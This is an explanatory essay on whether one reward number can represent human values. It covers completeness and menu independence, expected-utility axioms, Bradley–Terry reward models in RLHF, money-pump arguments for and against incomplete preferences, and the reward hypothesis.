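# Representing human values with one reward number: the assumptions of comparability and menu independence

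## What a single reward number assumes

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. An agent (a program that acts) takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive larger rewards later. A reward function is the rule that sets the reward for each outcome. For a video game, a designer can use the game's score as the reward. A chatbot has no such score, so engineers write a reward function by hand or train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer. In both cases, the reward function represents somebody's values with one number for each outcome.

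Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a reward function ranks every pair of outcomes it covers. Using one to represent values therefore assumes completeness, meaning that of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. It also assumes menu independence, meaning that the ranking of two options doesn't change when other options are added to or removed from the menu, which is the set of options available in a given choice. This is because an option's reward doesn't depend on the alternatives. A reply that scores 7 scores 7 whether the other available reply scores 2 or 9.

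Theorists have taken four positions on these assumptions. Some hold that reason requires them, so any sensible set of goals already fits a single scale. Others treat the scale as a useful approximation. Some philosophers reply that certain outcomes cannot be ranked against each other, and other critics, including economists, argue that an option's value can depend on what else is available. It is hard to judge between these positions without knowing exactly what a number adds to a set of judgments. The mathematics of that question is old and mostly simple.

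### From preferences to numbers

Before assigning numbers to outcomes, decision theorists define a preference relation, which records which outcomes are at least as good as which others, for a person or by some standard. The notation x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". If x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold, the two outcomes are equally good. If only x ≽ y holds, x is better. If neither holds, x and y are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

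Completeness requires that, for every pair of outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This rules out being unable to compare them, which is easy to mistake for indifference. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two. For example, someone equally happy with an apple or a banana is indifferent, but someone who has to rank justice against mercy may be unable to compare them.

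The other condition a relation needs is transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Without it, a person could prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. No assignment of numbers can represent those preferences, because the number for x would have to be greater than itself.

A utility function represents a preference relation ≽ by giving each outcome x a number u(x) such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. A preference relation on a finite set of outcomes has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. This basic result, stated in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015), is called a representation theorem.

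The relation "at least as large as" on numbers is complete and transitive, so any relation that a utility function represents must be too. Conversely, suppose ≽ is complete and transitive, and let u(x) be the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every outcome that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≽ y fails, then y ≽ x by completeness, so y's count includes every outcome in x's count. It also includes y itself, which x's count does not, so u(y) > u(x). Therefore u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y, which makes u a utility function for ≽.

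The second step uses completeness. Without it, counting still assigns a number to every outcome, so even two incomparable outcomes end up ranked or treated as equal. The numbers alone don't show which comparisons came from the relation and which came from the counting.

These numbers represent only the order of the outcomes. If three outcomes score 1, 2 and 3, then scores of 1, 50 and 1,000 would represent the same ranking. On some infinite sets, a ranking can be complete and transitive and still be impossible to represent with one number per outcome. Suppose replies vary continuously in safety and in helpfulness, and a designer ranks them by safety first, using helpfulness only to break ties. No way of giving each reply a single number reproduces that ranking.

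The relation so far compares outcomes in the abstract, while people and machines choose from menus. Dean's notes connect the two. Suppose we have a record of what a chooser picks from every possible menu, with more than one pick allowed when options tie. A single complete and transitive relation accounts for all the picks if and only if they meet two conditions. Under condition alpha, which the economist Amartya Sen named, an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed. Under condition beta, if two options are both chosen from a menu and one is still chosen after more options are added, so is the other. If the chooser always picks exactly one option, alpha alone is enough.

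Alpha is menu independence applied to choices, and ordinary behaviour can violate it. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine picks the $20 bottle from a list priced at $10, $20 and $30. If the $10 bottle is removed, the diner orders the $30 bottle, even though the $20 one is still available. Giving each bottle a fixed score cannot reproduce both orders.

Requiring a chooser to take exactly one option from every pair makes the preference relation built from those choices complete, even if the chooser thinks some of the options can't be compared. This matters a good deal once the choices become training data.

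### What chances add

A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose between actions when the result of each is certain, but an agent's actions usually have uncertain results. In reinforcement learning, the agent therefore maximises its expected return, which is the average over possible futures of the total reward it will collect, often with later rewards counting for less. If the numbers only represent a ranking, their averages are meaningless. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 rank three outcomes the same way as scores of 1, 50 and 1,000. A coin flip between the best and worst outcomes averages 2 with the first set, equal to the middle outcome, but 500.5 with the second, far above the middle outcome's 50.

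John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in the 1940s by asking for preferences over gambles, which they called lotteries, as well as over outcomes. Bowling and colleagues restate the four resulting axioms with fruit. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The third, lottery independence, is that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one with the same odds that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The fourth, continuity, is that if you rank apple above banana above chocolate, there are some odds at which you are indifferent between a sure banana and a gamble on apple or chocolate.

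A preference relation over lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order as the preferences. Only the zero and unit of u are arbitrary, so a·u + b, with a > 0, represents the same preferences, and no other utility function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures also differ only in their zero and unit.

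The utility scale comes from the break-even point. Suppose chocolate has a utility of 0 and the apple has a utility of 1. If the person is indifferent between a sure banana and a 70 per cent chance of the apple (with chocolate otherwise), the banana's utility is 0.7. Writing the three values as 20, 27 and 30 would change only the zero and the unit, but 0, 0.5 and 1 would be wrong because they imply a break-even point of 50 per cent. The sizes of differences are also meaningful on this scale. The step from chocolate to banana (0.7) is more than twice as large as the step from banana to apple (0.3).

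Completeness is a heavier demand here than it was for a short list of outcomes, because the person must be able to compare the banana with the gamble at every possible weight of the coin. If someone would take the gamble at 90 per cent, refuse it at 40 per cent and has no view at the weights between, the banana's utility for them is a range rather than a single figure such as 0.7. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify continuity as the axiom that makes one number sufficient. If it is dropped and the other three axioms are kept, a 1954 theorem by the mathematician Melvin Hausner gives a list of numbers instead, compared in order of priority. Their example is an outcome so unsafe that no gain, however large, would justify even the smallest chance of it.

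The theorem concerns whole outcomes, but an agent may collect reward at every step. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom about timing when they examine the "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal amounts to maximising expected total reward. The distinction hardly matters for a chatbot, since engineers usually give one score to a finished reply and apply no discount.

The axioms are exactly the conditions that preferences must meet for a single number to represent them, but this does not show that a rational person must satisfy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry reports that many reject completeness in particular as a requirement of rationality, because rationality governs the judgments people have and does not require them to have a judgment about everything.

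### How a reward model learns its score

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can look at two answers and pick one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore has raters compare replies. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score each reply, and the score serves as the reward for training the chatbot. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes the usual procedure.

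It begins with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a hidden strength p(i), a positive number, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j is

p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

Reward models use the same formula with strengths written as exponentials, p(i) = exp(r(i)), so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(i)) gives

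P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))) = σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means about 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 about 88 per cent.

To build the reward model, engineers take a language model and replace its usual output with a small layer that produces one number for a prompt and a reply together. The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training then looks for the scores under which the raters' actual choices were most probable, and it does this by minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

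−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the rejected reply scores 2 points higher. Each training step raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the rejected one's, by more when the loss is larger.

Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course that RLHF relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to justify a single score, but that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for rater data. He notes that preferences drift, depend on framing, and involve many qualities at once. Another problem is that the theorem gets its scale from choices between gambles, which raters are never shown. A Bradley–Terry score gets its scale from how consistently people choose. If 99 per cent of raters prefer correct spelling to a typo, the gap in score is about 4.6. If 70 per cent prefer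 the reply with the sounder medical advice, the gap is about 0.85. The chatbot's training averages these scores as if they measured importance rather than consistency.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) raise a related doubt in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They ask why a model that statisticians developed for matching players in games should convert comparisons of replies into reward values, especially when raters compare each reply with only a few others. The comparison with games is also relevant to completeness, because a chess game always ends in a win, a loss or a draw, while a comparison between two replies may not have a definite result. The method gives it one anyway, at three separate points.

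The question put to raters can hide the fact that they cannot compare two replies. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models, running from "A much better" to "B much better" with no middle option, so every rater had to favour one reply. Other interfaces, such as the public site LMArena, let raters choose a tie. But a tie records indifference, so a rater who cannot compare the replies has to misuse that option or guess. Lambert writes that, in practice, almost everyone then reduces the answers to chosen and rejected before training. The trained model gives every reply a score, which implies a comparison between any two replies, including kinds of pairs that its raters could not compare. A 60–40 split among raters produces a gap of about 0.4 between the scores whether each rater wavers, six in ten are sure of one answer and four in ten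 of the other, or nobody can compare the replies and a habit such as favouring the longer one produces the split.

The scoring function takes only a prompt and one reply as input, so it assumes menu independence: a reply's score cannot depend on the other replies on offer. One common training procedure also relies on this assumption. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, raters ranked between four and nine replies at once, and the engineers then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine replies thus became 36 pairwise judgments, which is harmless only if the other seven replies made no difference to each judgment. Developers also use the trained scoring model on menus unlike those it learned from, for instance when they generate many replies to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

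### Three conditions with one name

Several different conditions in this literature have "independence" in their names, and two or three of them are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Evidence against one may not count against another.

Menu independence, as above, concerns rankings. Adding or removing other options must not change which of two options ranks higher.

Ratio independence is the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's version of the principle for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. It requires the odds of choosing one option over another to be the same on every menu that contains both. Luce described it as a probabilistic form of the older principle, which is how the two came to share a name, but it is stricter. Suppose people offered A and B choose A 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of four to one. Then C, a near-copy of A, is added to the menu. If C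 takes half of A's share and none of B's, the shares become 40 per cent for A, 20 for B and 40 for C. People still choose A more often than B, so the ranking of the two is unchanged, but the odds have fallen to two to one, which violates ratio independence.

A reward model relies on the stronger condition whenever the Bradley–Terry formula is extended to longer lists. The RLHF Book gives the standard extension, the Plackett–Luce model, in which the probability that a reply ranks first is exp(r) for that reply divided by the sum of exp(r) for every reply on the list. The sum cancels when one reply's probability is divided by another's, so the odds between them depend only on their two scores. Pairwise data alone cannot test this, because the test needs a menu of at least three replies.

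Lottery independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, concerns the chances within a gamble, not the menu of options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls it "independence of irrelevant alternatives" when listing what a reward function requires, and cites the Allais paradox against it. The paper's point about the axiom is sound, but a reader who relies on the label will wrongly conclude that Allais found people's rankings changing with the menu.

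In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais designed an example with two choices. In the first, option 1A is $1 million for certain, and option 1B is an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, option 2A is an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and option 2B is a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take 1A and then 2B. But the two choices differ only in an 89 per cent share common to both options, which is worth $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under lottery independence this share should not affect the preference, so anyone who takes 1A should also take 2A. Preferring 1A means that 0.11·u($1m) is greater than 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0), and preferring 2B means that it is smaller.

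So no expected utility function fits both choices. The choices are still consistent with menu independence, because a person could make both by following one fixed ranking of all four gambles on every menu, with 1A above 1B and 2B above 2A. Conversely, someone who maximises expected utility on each menu, but with a different utility function for each, satisfies lottery independence on every menu and can still violate menu independence.

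### Three replies and a weight

An example illustrates the first assumption. Suppose a developer rates three replies to the same prompt for helpfulness and safety, each from 0 to 10. Reply A gets 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, or (9, 2). Reply B gets (3, 8), and reply A+, a slightly more helpful version of A, gets (9.5, 2).

The ratings alone are enough to rank A+ above A, because A+ is more helpful and just as safe. Decision theorists say that A+ dominates A. Dominance does not rank B against either A or A+, because B is better than each of them on one count and worse on the other.

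Suppose the developer combines the ratings into a reward, w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × safety, with the weight w between 0 and 1. Then A scores 2 + 7w, B scores 8 − 5w and A+ scores 2 + 7.5w.

| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | A+ | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.10 | 6.50 | 4.25 | B, A+, A |
| 0.49 | 5.43 | 5.55 | 5.68 | A+, B, A |
| 0.70 | 6.90 | 4.50 | 7.25 | A+, A, B |

A+ beats A in every row. The other two comparisons depend on the weight w. A+ overtakes B at w = 0.48, and A overtakes B at w = 0.5. All three orders agree with the ratings the developer supplied, which contain no information about w.

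Multiplying the two ratings instead of taking a weighted sum causes the same problem. It gives 18 for A, 24 for B and 19 for A+, which again ranks B against the others, this time without any visible weight. The developer also cannot record "no verdict" by giving A and B the same number. At w = 0.5 both score 5.5, but A+ scores 5.75 and so beats B as well as A, and the ratings do not support ranking A+ above B. To keep only the verdict that the ratings support, the developer would need to use many weights and rank one reply above another only when it scores higher under every one of them. Decision theorists call this approach a multi-utility representation.

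The developer may have good reasons for a particular weight. A children's tutor, for example, should probably give safety more weight than a tool for professional chemists does. In that case w expresses a further value judgment, and the comparison of A with B depends on it. The weight is a problem when nobody made that judgment and it was included only because the format requires one.

In a learned reward model, nobody sets w explicitly; it is implicit in the scores fitted to the raters' choices. Suppose raters choose A+ over A 90 per cent of the time, since that comparison is easy, but split evenly when comparing B with either A or A+. This is roughly what one would expect from people who cannot rank B against either option but must choose one. If they thought A and B exactly equal in value, the improvement in A+ should have led them to favour it over B. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits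 all three results, because the two even splits require all three scores to be equal and the 90 per cent requires a gap between A and A+. With the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores put B halfway between A and A+. The model then predicts that people choose A+ over A 76 per cent of the time, A+ over B 64 per cent, and B over A 64 per cent. More data with the same proportions would not change these figures, so the model would still rank B above A even though raters split evenly between them.

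## The case that rational goals fit one scale

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, stated the strict view in 2004. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number received over time. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning would also solve artificial intelligence.

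Mathematicians have largely worked out which preferences a reward can represent. But people still disagree about the philosophical question of whether a rational agent must have preferences of that kind.

### What the theorems establish

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference relation over histories, where a history is the full sequence of what an agent observes and does, and over gambles on histories. If the relation satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function over whole histories represents it. The reward for each step can then simply be the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each one depends on everything that has happened since the start, so computing it may take more memory than any agent or observer has.

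Engineers want a reward that they can compute from the latest step alone. For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that placing a step t in front of two possible futures multiply the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, whichever two futures they are. A preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function of the form

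u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step, h is the rest of the history and γ(t) is the discount on what comes later. Suppose two futures have utilities of 10 and 2, and a step has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9. With that step in front, the utilities become 8 and 0.8, so the difference shrinks from 8 to 7.2. If γ is 1, the difference stays at 8, and the agent does not mind which of the two futures the extra step delays.

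Some ordinary goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a night guard should check a different door on each of two rounds. The better choice on the second round then depends on which door the guard checked first. A reward computed only from the latest step scores the second check the same way whatever the guard did first, so it cannot express this goal. Engineers usually fix this by adding a record of the first check to the information they use to compute the reward.

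Sutton's hypothesis uses a plain sum, with no discount. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, worked out when a plain sum is enough. They started from memorylessness, the condition that an agent comparing futures from its present state can ignore how it got there. This condition leads to two numbers for each step, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that comes afterwards, so it does not by itself guarantee a plain sum.

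The multiplier can change the order of outcomes. Suppose a traveller, judging each leg of a trip separately, prefers a night train to a coach for the first leg and a castle tour to a walk for the second. The train has a reward of 2 but leaves the traveller exhausted, so its multiplier is 0.1. The coach has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. The tour is worth 5 and the walk 4. The train followed by the tour is worth 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, while the coach followed by the walk is worth 1 + 1 × 4 = 5. The trip made of the two less attractive legs is better, but a plain sum of rewards would rank it lower, at 5 against 7. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to rule out such cases by making every multiplier equal to 1. Bowling and colleagues later proved that additivity is equivalent to their fifth axiom with γ fixed at 1, given the other four.

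The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a fixed rule about what to do in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other will express such a goal. This reward identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't represent anyone's view of how good the alternatives are.

Bowling and colleagues say their result neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. They defend transitivity by arguing that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. They give no such defence of completeness, and they point to axioms published by the mathematician Robert Aumann in 1962 that do not require completeness.

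Lottery independence also excludes some familiar goals. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest service whose average safety margin is not below zero. Plan X has a speed of 5 and a margin of 0, and plan Y has a speed of 9 and a margin of −1. Y breaks the limit, so the firm prefers X. Plan Z has a speed of 5 and a margin of 2. A coin flip between X and Z averages a speed of 5 and a margin of 1, while a coin flip between Y and Z averages a speed of 7 and a margin of 0.5. Both flips meet the limit, so the firm prefers the faster one, which contains Y. Mixing each plan with Z has reversed the firm's preference, which violates lottery independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that objectives of this type don't always fit their definition of a goal. An engineer could just as well conclude that the definition is too narrow, since it is normal to want to go as fast as a safety limit allows.

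### Trading down to a worse outcome

Philosophers who think reason requires the axioms usually rely on money-pump arguments, which aim to show that anyone who violates an axiom could end up knowingly paying for something they could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with the example of a newly hired professor in 1955. The professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges $20 for each swap the professor wants to make. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

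An agent with incomplete preferences seems to face a similar danger. Suppose three outcomes are related like the replies A, A+ and B, so that A+ is slightly better than A and the agent cannot rank B against either. The agent starts with A+, and someone offers it B in exchange. It does not prefer A+ to B, so its preferences allow the swap, and it accepts. Someone then offers it A in exchange for B. Its preferences allow this swap too, and it accepts again. It now has A, which it considers worse than the A+ it gave up.

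This version is fairly weak, because the agent's preferences allow both swaps but don't require them. The agent might keep B, and then it has lost nothing by its own standards. Gustafsson grants this, and also argues that a careful agent would refuse the first swap, since accepting cannot lead to anything it prefers to A+ and might lead to A. He then designs a series of offers that exploits this caution.

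The series also uses A−, which is slightly worse than A, and B−, which is slightly worse than B. The agent cannot rank any version of A against either version of B. It starts with A+ and knows all four offers in advance. Accepting any offer ends the series. The agent predicts its later choices before making the earlier ones, so the table is easiest to read from the bottom up.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | A careful agent's choice |
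|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− or B | Accept: A− is worse than A, and B is not better |
| 2 | A− | B | Either, as it cannot rank them |
| 3 | B | A+ or B− | Accept: B− is worse than B, and A+ is not better |
| 4 | B− | A+ | Either, as it cannot rank them |

The agent accepts the first offer and swaps A+ for A, although it could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers. Caution requires it to accept, so this argument is much stronger than the two-swap version.

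Gustafsson thinks it hardly matters that nobody is likely to meet such a trader. He assumes that if preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Otherwise, a person's rationality would depend on whom they happened to meet.

He also answers the objection that nobody can have a judgment about everything. He treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can work out any sum without having stored it. Someone can therefore have complete preferences without having thought about every pair of outcomes. The axiom excludes only people who would compare two outcomes and still reach no ranking.

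### Refusing what is worse than a forgone option

Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, replies that an agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped A+ for B then refuses A, which doesn't go against its preferences because it never preferred A to B. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Such an agent passes up an option only when at least one later outcome is no worse, so it always has an acceptable option left.

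Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent discards any available plan that it ranks below another, or that it ranked below another at an earlier stage, and chooses freely among the rest. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never ends up with a sure loss, whether outcomes are certain or uncertain. Without the condition about earlier stages, an agent that reasons backwards from its later choices can still end up with something worse than it could have had.

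The policy also protects the agent in the series of four offers. The agent will not take A− at the second offer if it refused A at the first, and it will not take B− at the fourth if it refused B at the third. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to B or A+, so the agent no longer has a reason to accept A out of caution.

Gustafsson anticipated a reply like this. He concedes that his argument would fail if rationality required people to follow a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it, but he denies that there is such a requirement. He relies on the principle that only options still available should affect what it is rational to choose. Once the agent has exchanged A+ for B, it can't get A+ back, so A+ should no longer affect its choice, just as the money spent on a ticket shouldn't affect whether one keeps watching a film one has stopped enjoying. The agent can now choose only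 between B and A, which it cannot rank, so it may take A.

Ignoring past choices is a good principle when someone has a preference among the remaining options. People who sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket would rather leave. But the agent choosing between B and A has no preference between them, so it can take A+ into account without choosing an option it likes less. The professor with cyclic preferences could stick to a plan only by at some point refusing a preferred contract. Money-pump arguments are therefore much more convincing against cyclic preferences than against incomplete ones.

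Gustafsson's position also has the odd consequence that an agent acts irrationally if it swaps A+ for B, even when it is certain that it will refuse A later. On his account, the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent will do afterwards. He accepts this consequence, noting that his premises do not mention the agent's beliefs. But it is hard to see what an agent with that certainty has to be careful about.

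Thornley stresses that philosophers use these arguments to conclude that rational agents must have complete preferences, whereas some AI researchers conclude that advanced AI systems will have them. The policy is especially damaging to the prediction about AI systems, since a capable system could adopt it whether or not rationality requires it to. Completeness is also a premise in Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and full-strength lottery independence, though not in his argument against cycles.

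Petersen's post supports a proposal to build AI systems that are willing to shut down because they have no preference between certain outcomes. A commenter objected that the rule just makes the agent complete its preferences at the start instead of later. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves like an agent with a complete ranking on which that plan is best, and the commenter thought this would defeat the purpose of the proposal. Petersen's post compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Anyone who sees which way the mule is walking can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone the other way.

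The commenter is right that some complete ranking will fit the agent's behaviour once it has a plan. But that ranking would be a misleading description of the agent's values, because it would put B above A even though the agent might happily take A on another occasion. The policy also has a drawback, which is that the agent's choice between A and B depends on options that are no longer available. The agent refuses A if it has passed up A+, but may take A if it has not. A reward that gives A and B the same scores on both occasions can't reproduce this behaviour.

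Gambles raise a separate problem for agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Each box is equally likely to contain A or B, so the left box seems clearly preferable because of the extra dollar. But if the agent cannot rank A against B even when a dollar is added to one of them, then it cannot rank the boxes' actual contents, however the coin landed. Some philosophers infer that the agent may take either box. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it must prefer the box with the better chances. If so, an agent that cannot rank the possible outcomes can still be required to rank the gambles.

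### Whether choosing is ranking

A simpler argument for completeness is that an agent always has to do something. *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, began with the question of how anyone could compare a world where the only food is peach ice cream with a world where Shakespeare never existed. One participant answered that a real system offered a choice is "going to do something", even where the model contains no preferences. Another suggested giving the agent a button for each world and a third button that chooses at random. If pressing the third button counts as indifference, the agent's preferences are complete by definition.

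Defining an agent's preferences by its choices can make those preferences inconsistent. Suppose an agent always chooses A+ over A, but picks at random when B is one of the two options. Under this definition, it is indifferent between B and A+ and between B and A. Transitivity then requires it to be indifferent between A+ and A, but it prefers A+. A participant who proposed this definition admitted that any real agent would then violate some of the other axioms.

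Thornley also uses a small improvement like A+ to distinguish indifference from the inability to rank. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, they were not indifferent, even though they would pick one if they had to.

Economists have started to apply related ideas to real data. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option a lower and an upper utility instead of a single one, so some options may not be comparable. They show that aggregate data on choices can be enough to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, provided there is an instrumental variable, an outside factor that lets statisticians separate one influence on behaviour from another. Such a rejection would be impossible if making a choice were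 the same as having a ranking. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

So the need to act guarantees that there will be choices, but not that a ranking lies behind them.

### Separating the goal from the world

Engineers have a more practical reason to favour rewards. With a reward, they can specify what someone wants without describing how the world works. In the framework of Bowling and colleagues, a goal ranks histories without reference to the environment, which determines which histories can happen. A designer can reward a robot for delivering parcels undamaged before knowing anything about the roads, and can use the same reward in another city, whereas a list of turns would fail if a street on the route were closed. Bowling and colleagues add that if a goal were simply a prescribed behaviour, an agent would need intelligence for little except carrying it out.

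They also give a procedure for constructing the reward. It sorts a limited set of short histories by the designer's preferences, then finds the odds at which a gamble between the best and worst histories would be exactly as good as each of the others. From these odds it calculates a reward and a discount for every possible step. Sorting time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps, but the procedure assumes that the designer can answer every question about their preferences.

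All this is a good reason to state goals in terms of outcomes, but not to use just one number. A multi-utility representation also doesn't specify roads, so it could direct the robot in both cities while leaving some deliveries unranked.

The separation implies menu independence. If a designer ranks all histories before knowing which are possible, the ranking of any two cannot depend on which other histories are possible. None of the five axioms states this condition, because the framework assumes it from the start.

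Defenders of the strict view usually handle apparent exceptions by describing the outcomes in more detail. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. The value of staying at home seems to depend on the alternative. Gustafsson treats staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one as two different outcomes, so a single fixed ranking can cover them all. Since enough redescription could excuse any behaviour, he counts two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. Applying this rule requires a judgment about which concerns are reasonable, which the axioms don't provide.

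Abel and colleagues accept the theorem about the five axioms but warn that a designer who writes down a reward forces the goal to obey all five, even if the values behind it do not. Their examples of hard comparisons include happiness with justice, and a walk on the beach with eating breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as mass or length. They conclude that a reward can encode only goals that involve neither incomparable nor incommensurable values. This goes slightly too far, because completeness requires ranking every pair, not a shared unit. Someone may always prefer the walk to the breakfast without measuring both in a common unit. But they are right about incomparable values, which counts against Sutton's hypothesis that reward can express all goals.

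Abel and colleagues credit the hypothesis with much of the field's success and don't want to abandon rewards. They recommend that researchers learn what each axiom excludes and stay open to other ways of stating a goal, such as constraints or logical conditions. The taxi firm could then state its safety limit as a constraint, instead of looking for a penalty with roughly the same effect.

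## The case that one score is a good enough approximation

Engineers can train a chatbot on a single score without believing that reason requires one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, calls the reward "a scalar modeling device" and distinguishes it from human values. On this view, the Bradley–Terry formula is a convenient summary of raters' comparisons and doesn't imply that their values lie on a scale. Zhao grants that labels also reflect fatigue, unclear instructions and real disagreement.

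The score summarizes only preferences between replies to the same prompt, because those are the only replies raters compare. Adding 5 points to every reply to one prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 7 on a medical question can't be compared with a score of 4 on a poem. Zhao also points out that when a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a short one that omits a caveat, the label doesn't record how much the rater valued caution or brevity. The model has to infer this from many other comparisons.

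If a score is only a summary, the fact that raters sometimes violate completeness or transitivity is a weak objection. The violations matter to the extent that they lead to bad predictions or to worse replies being ranked above better ones.

### Judgments as noisy measurements

In the usual noise model, a rater perceives each reply's score plus a random error, and picks whichever reply seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the chance of picking one reply over another is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Any single judgment may be wrong, but the errors favour neither reply, so they average out over many judgments. Engineers can make some of the raters' habits average out too. For example, if raters tend to pick whichever reply they see first, showing the replies in random order cancels the effect.

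The model predicts that people will sometimes contradict themselves, especially when two replies are close in score. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small test. Participants compared replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one reply drew on stored information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 (68.0 per cent). Agreement was 73.9 per cent where they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6 per cent where they had called it "slightly better".

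This is compatible with fixed scores. If all the comparisons were equally noisy, and each answer matched the rater's underlying preference 80 per cent of the time, two answers to the same comparison would agree 68 per cent of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An 80 per cent match rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4. But, as with a split vote, raters who cannot compare the replies could produce the same pattern. The sample is also too small to show that agreement was really higher for the stronger preferences. And since participants could answer "about the same", some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals.

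The researchers then tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments, because the others were too inconsistent. That is reasonable for predicting clear preferences, but it leaves out the comparisons where completeness is most doubtful.

Averages over many people can be very stable even if individuals waver. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split human judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each half separately. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, a bias that most raters share, such as a liking for long replies, would appear in both halves, so a stable average can still measure the wrong thing.

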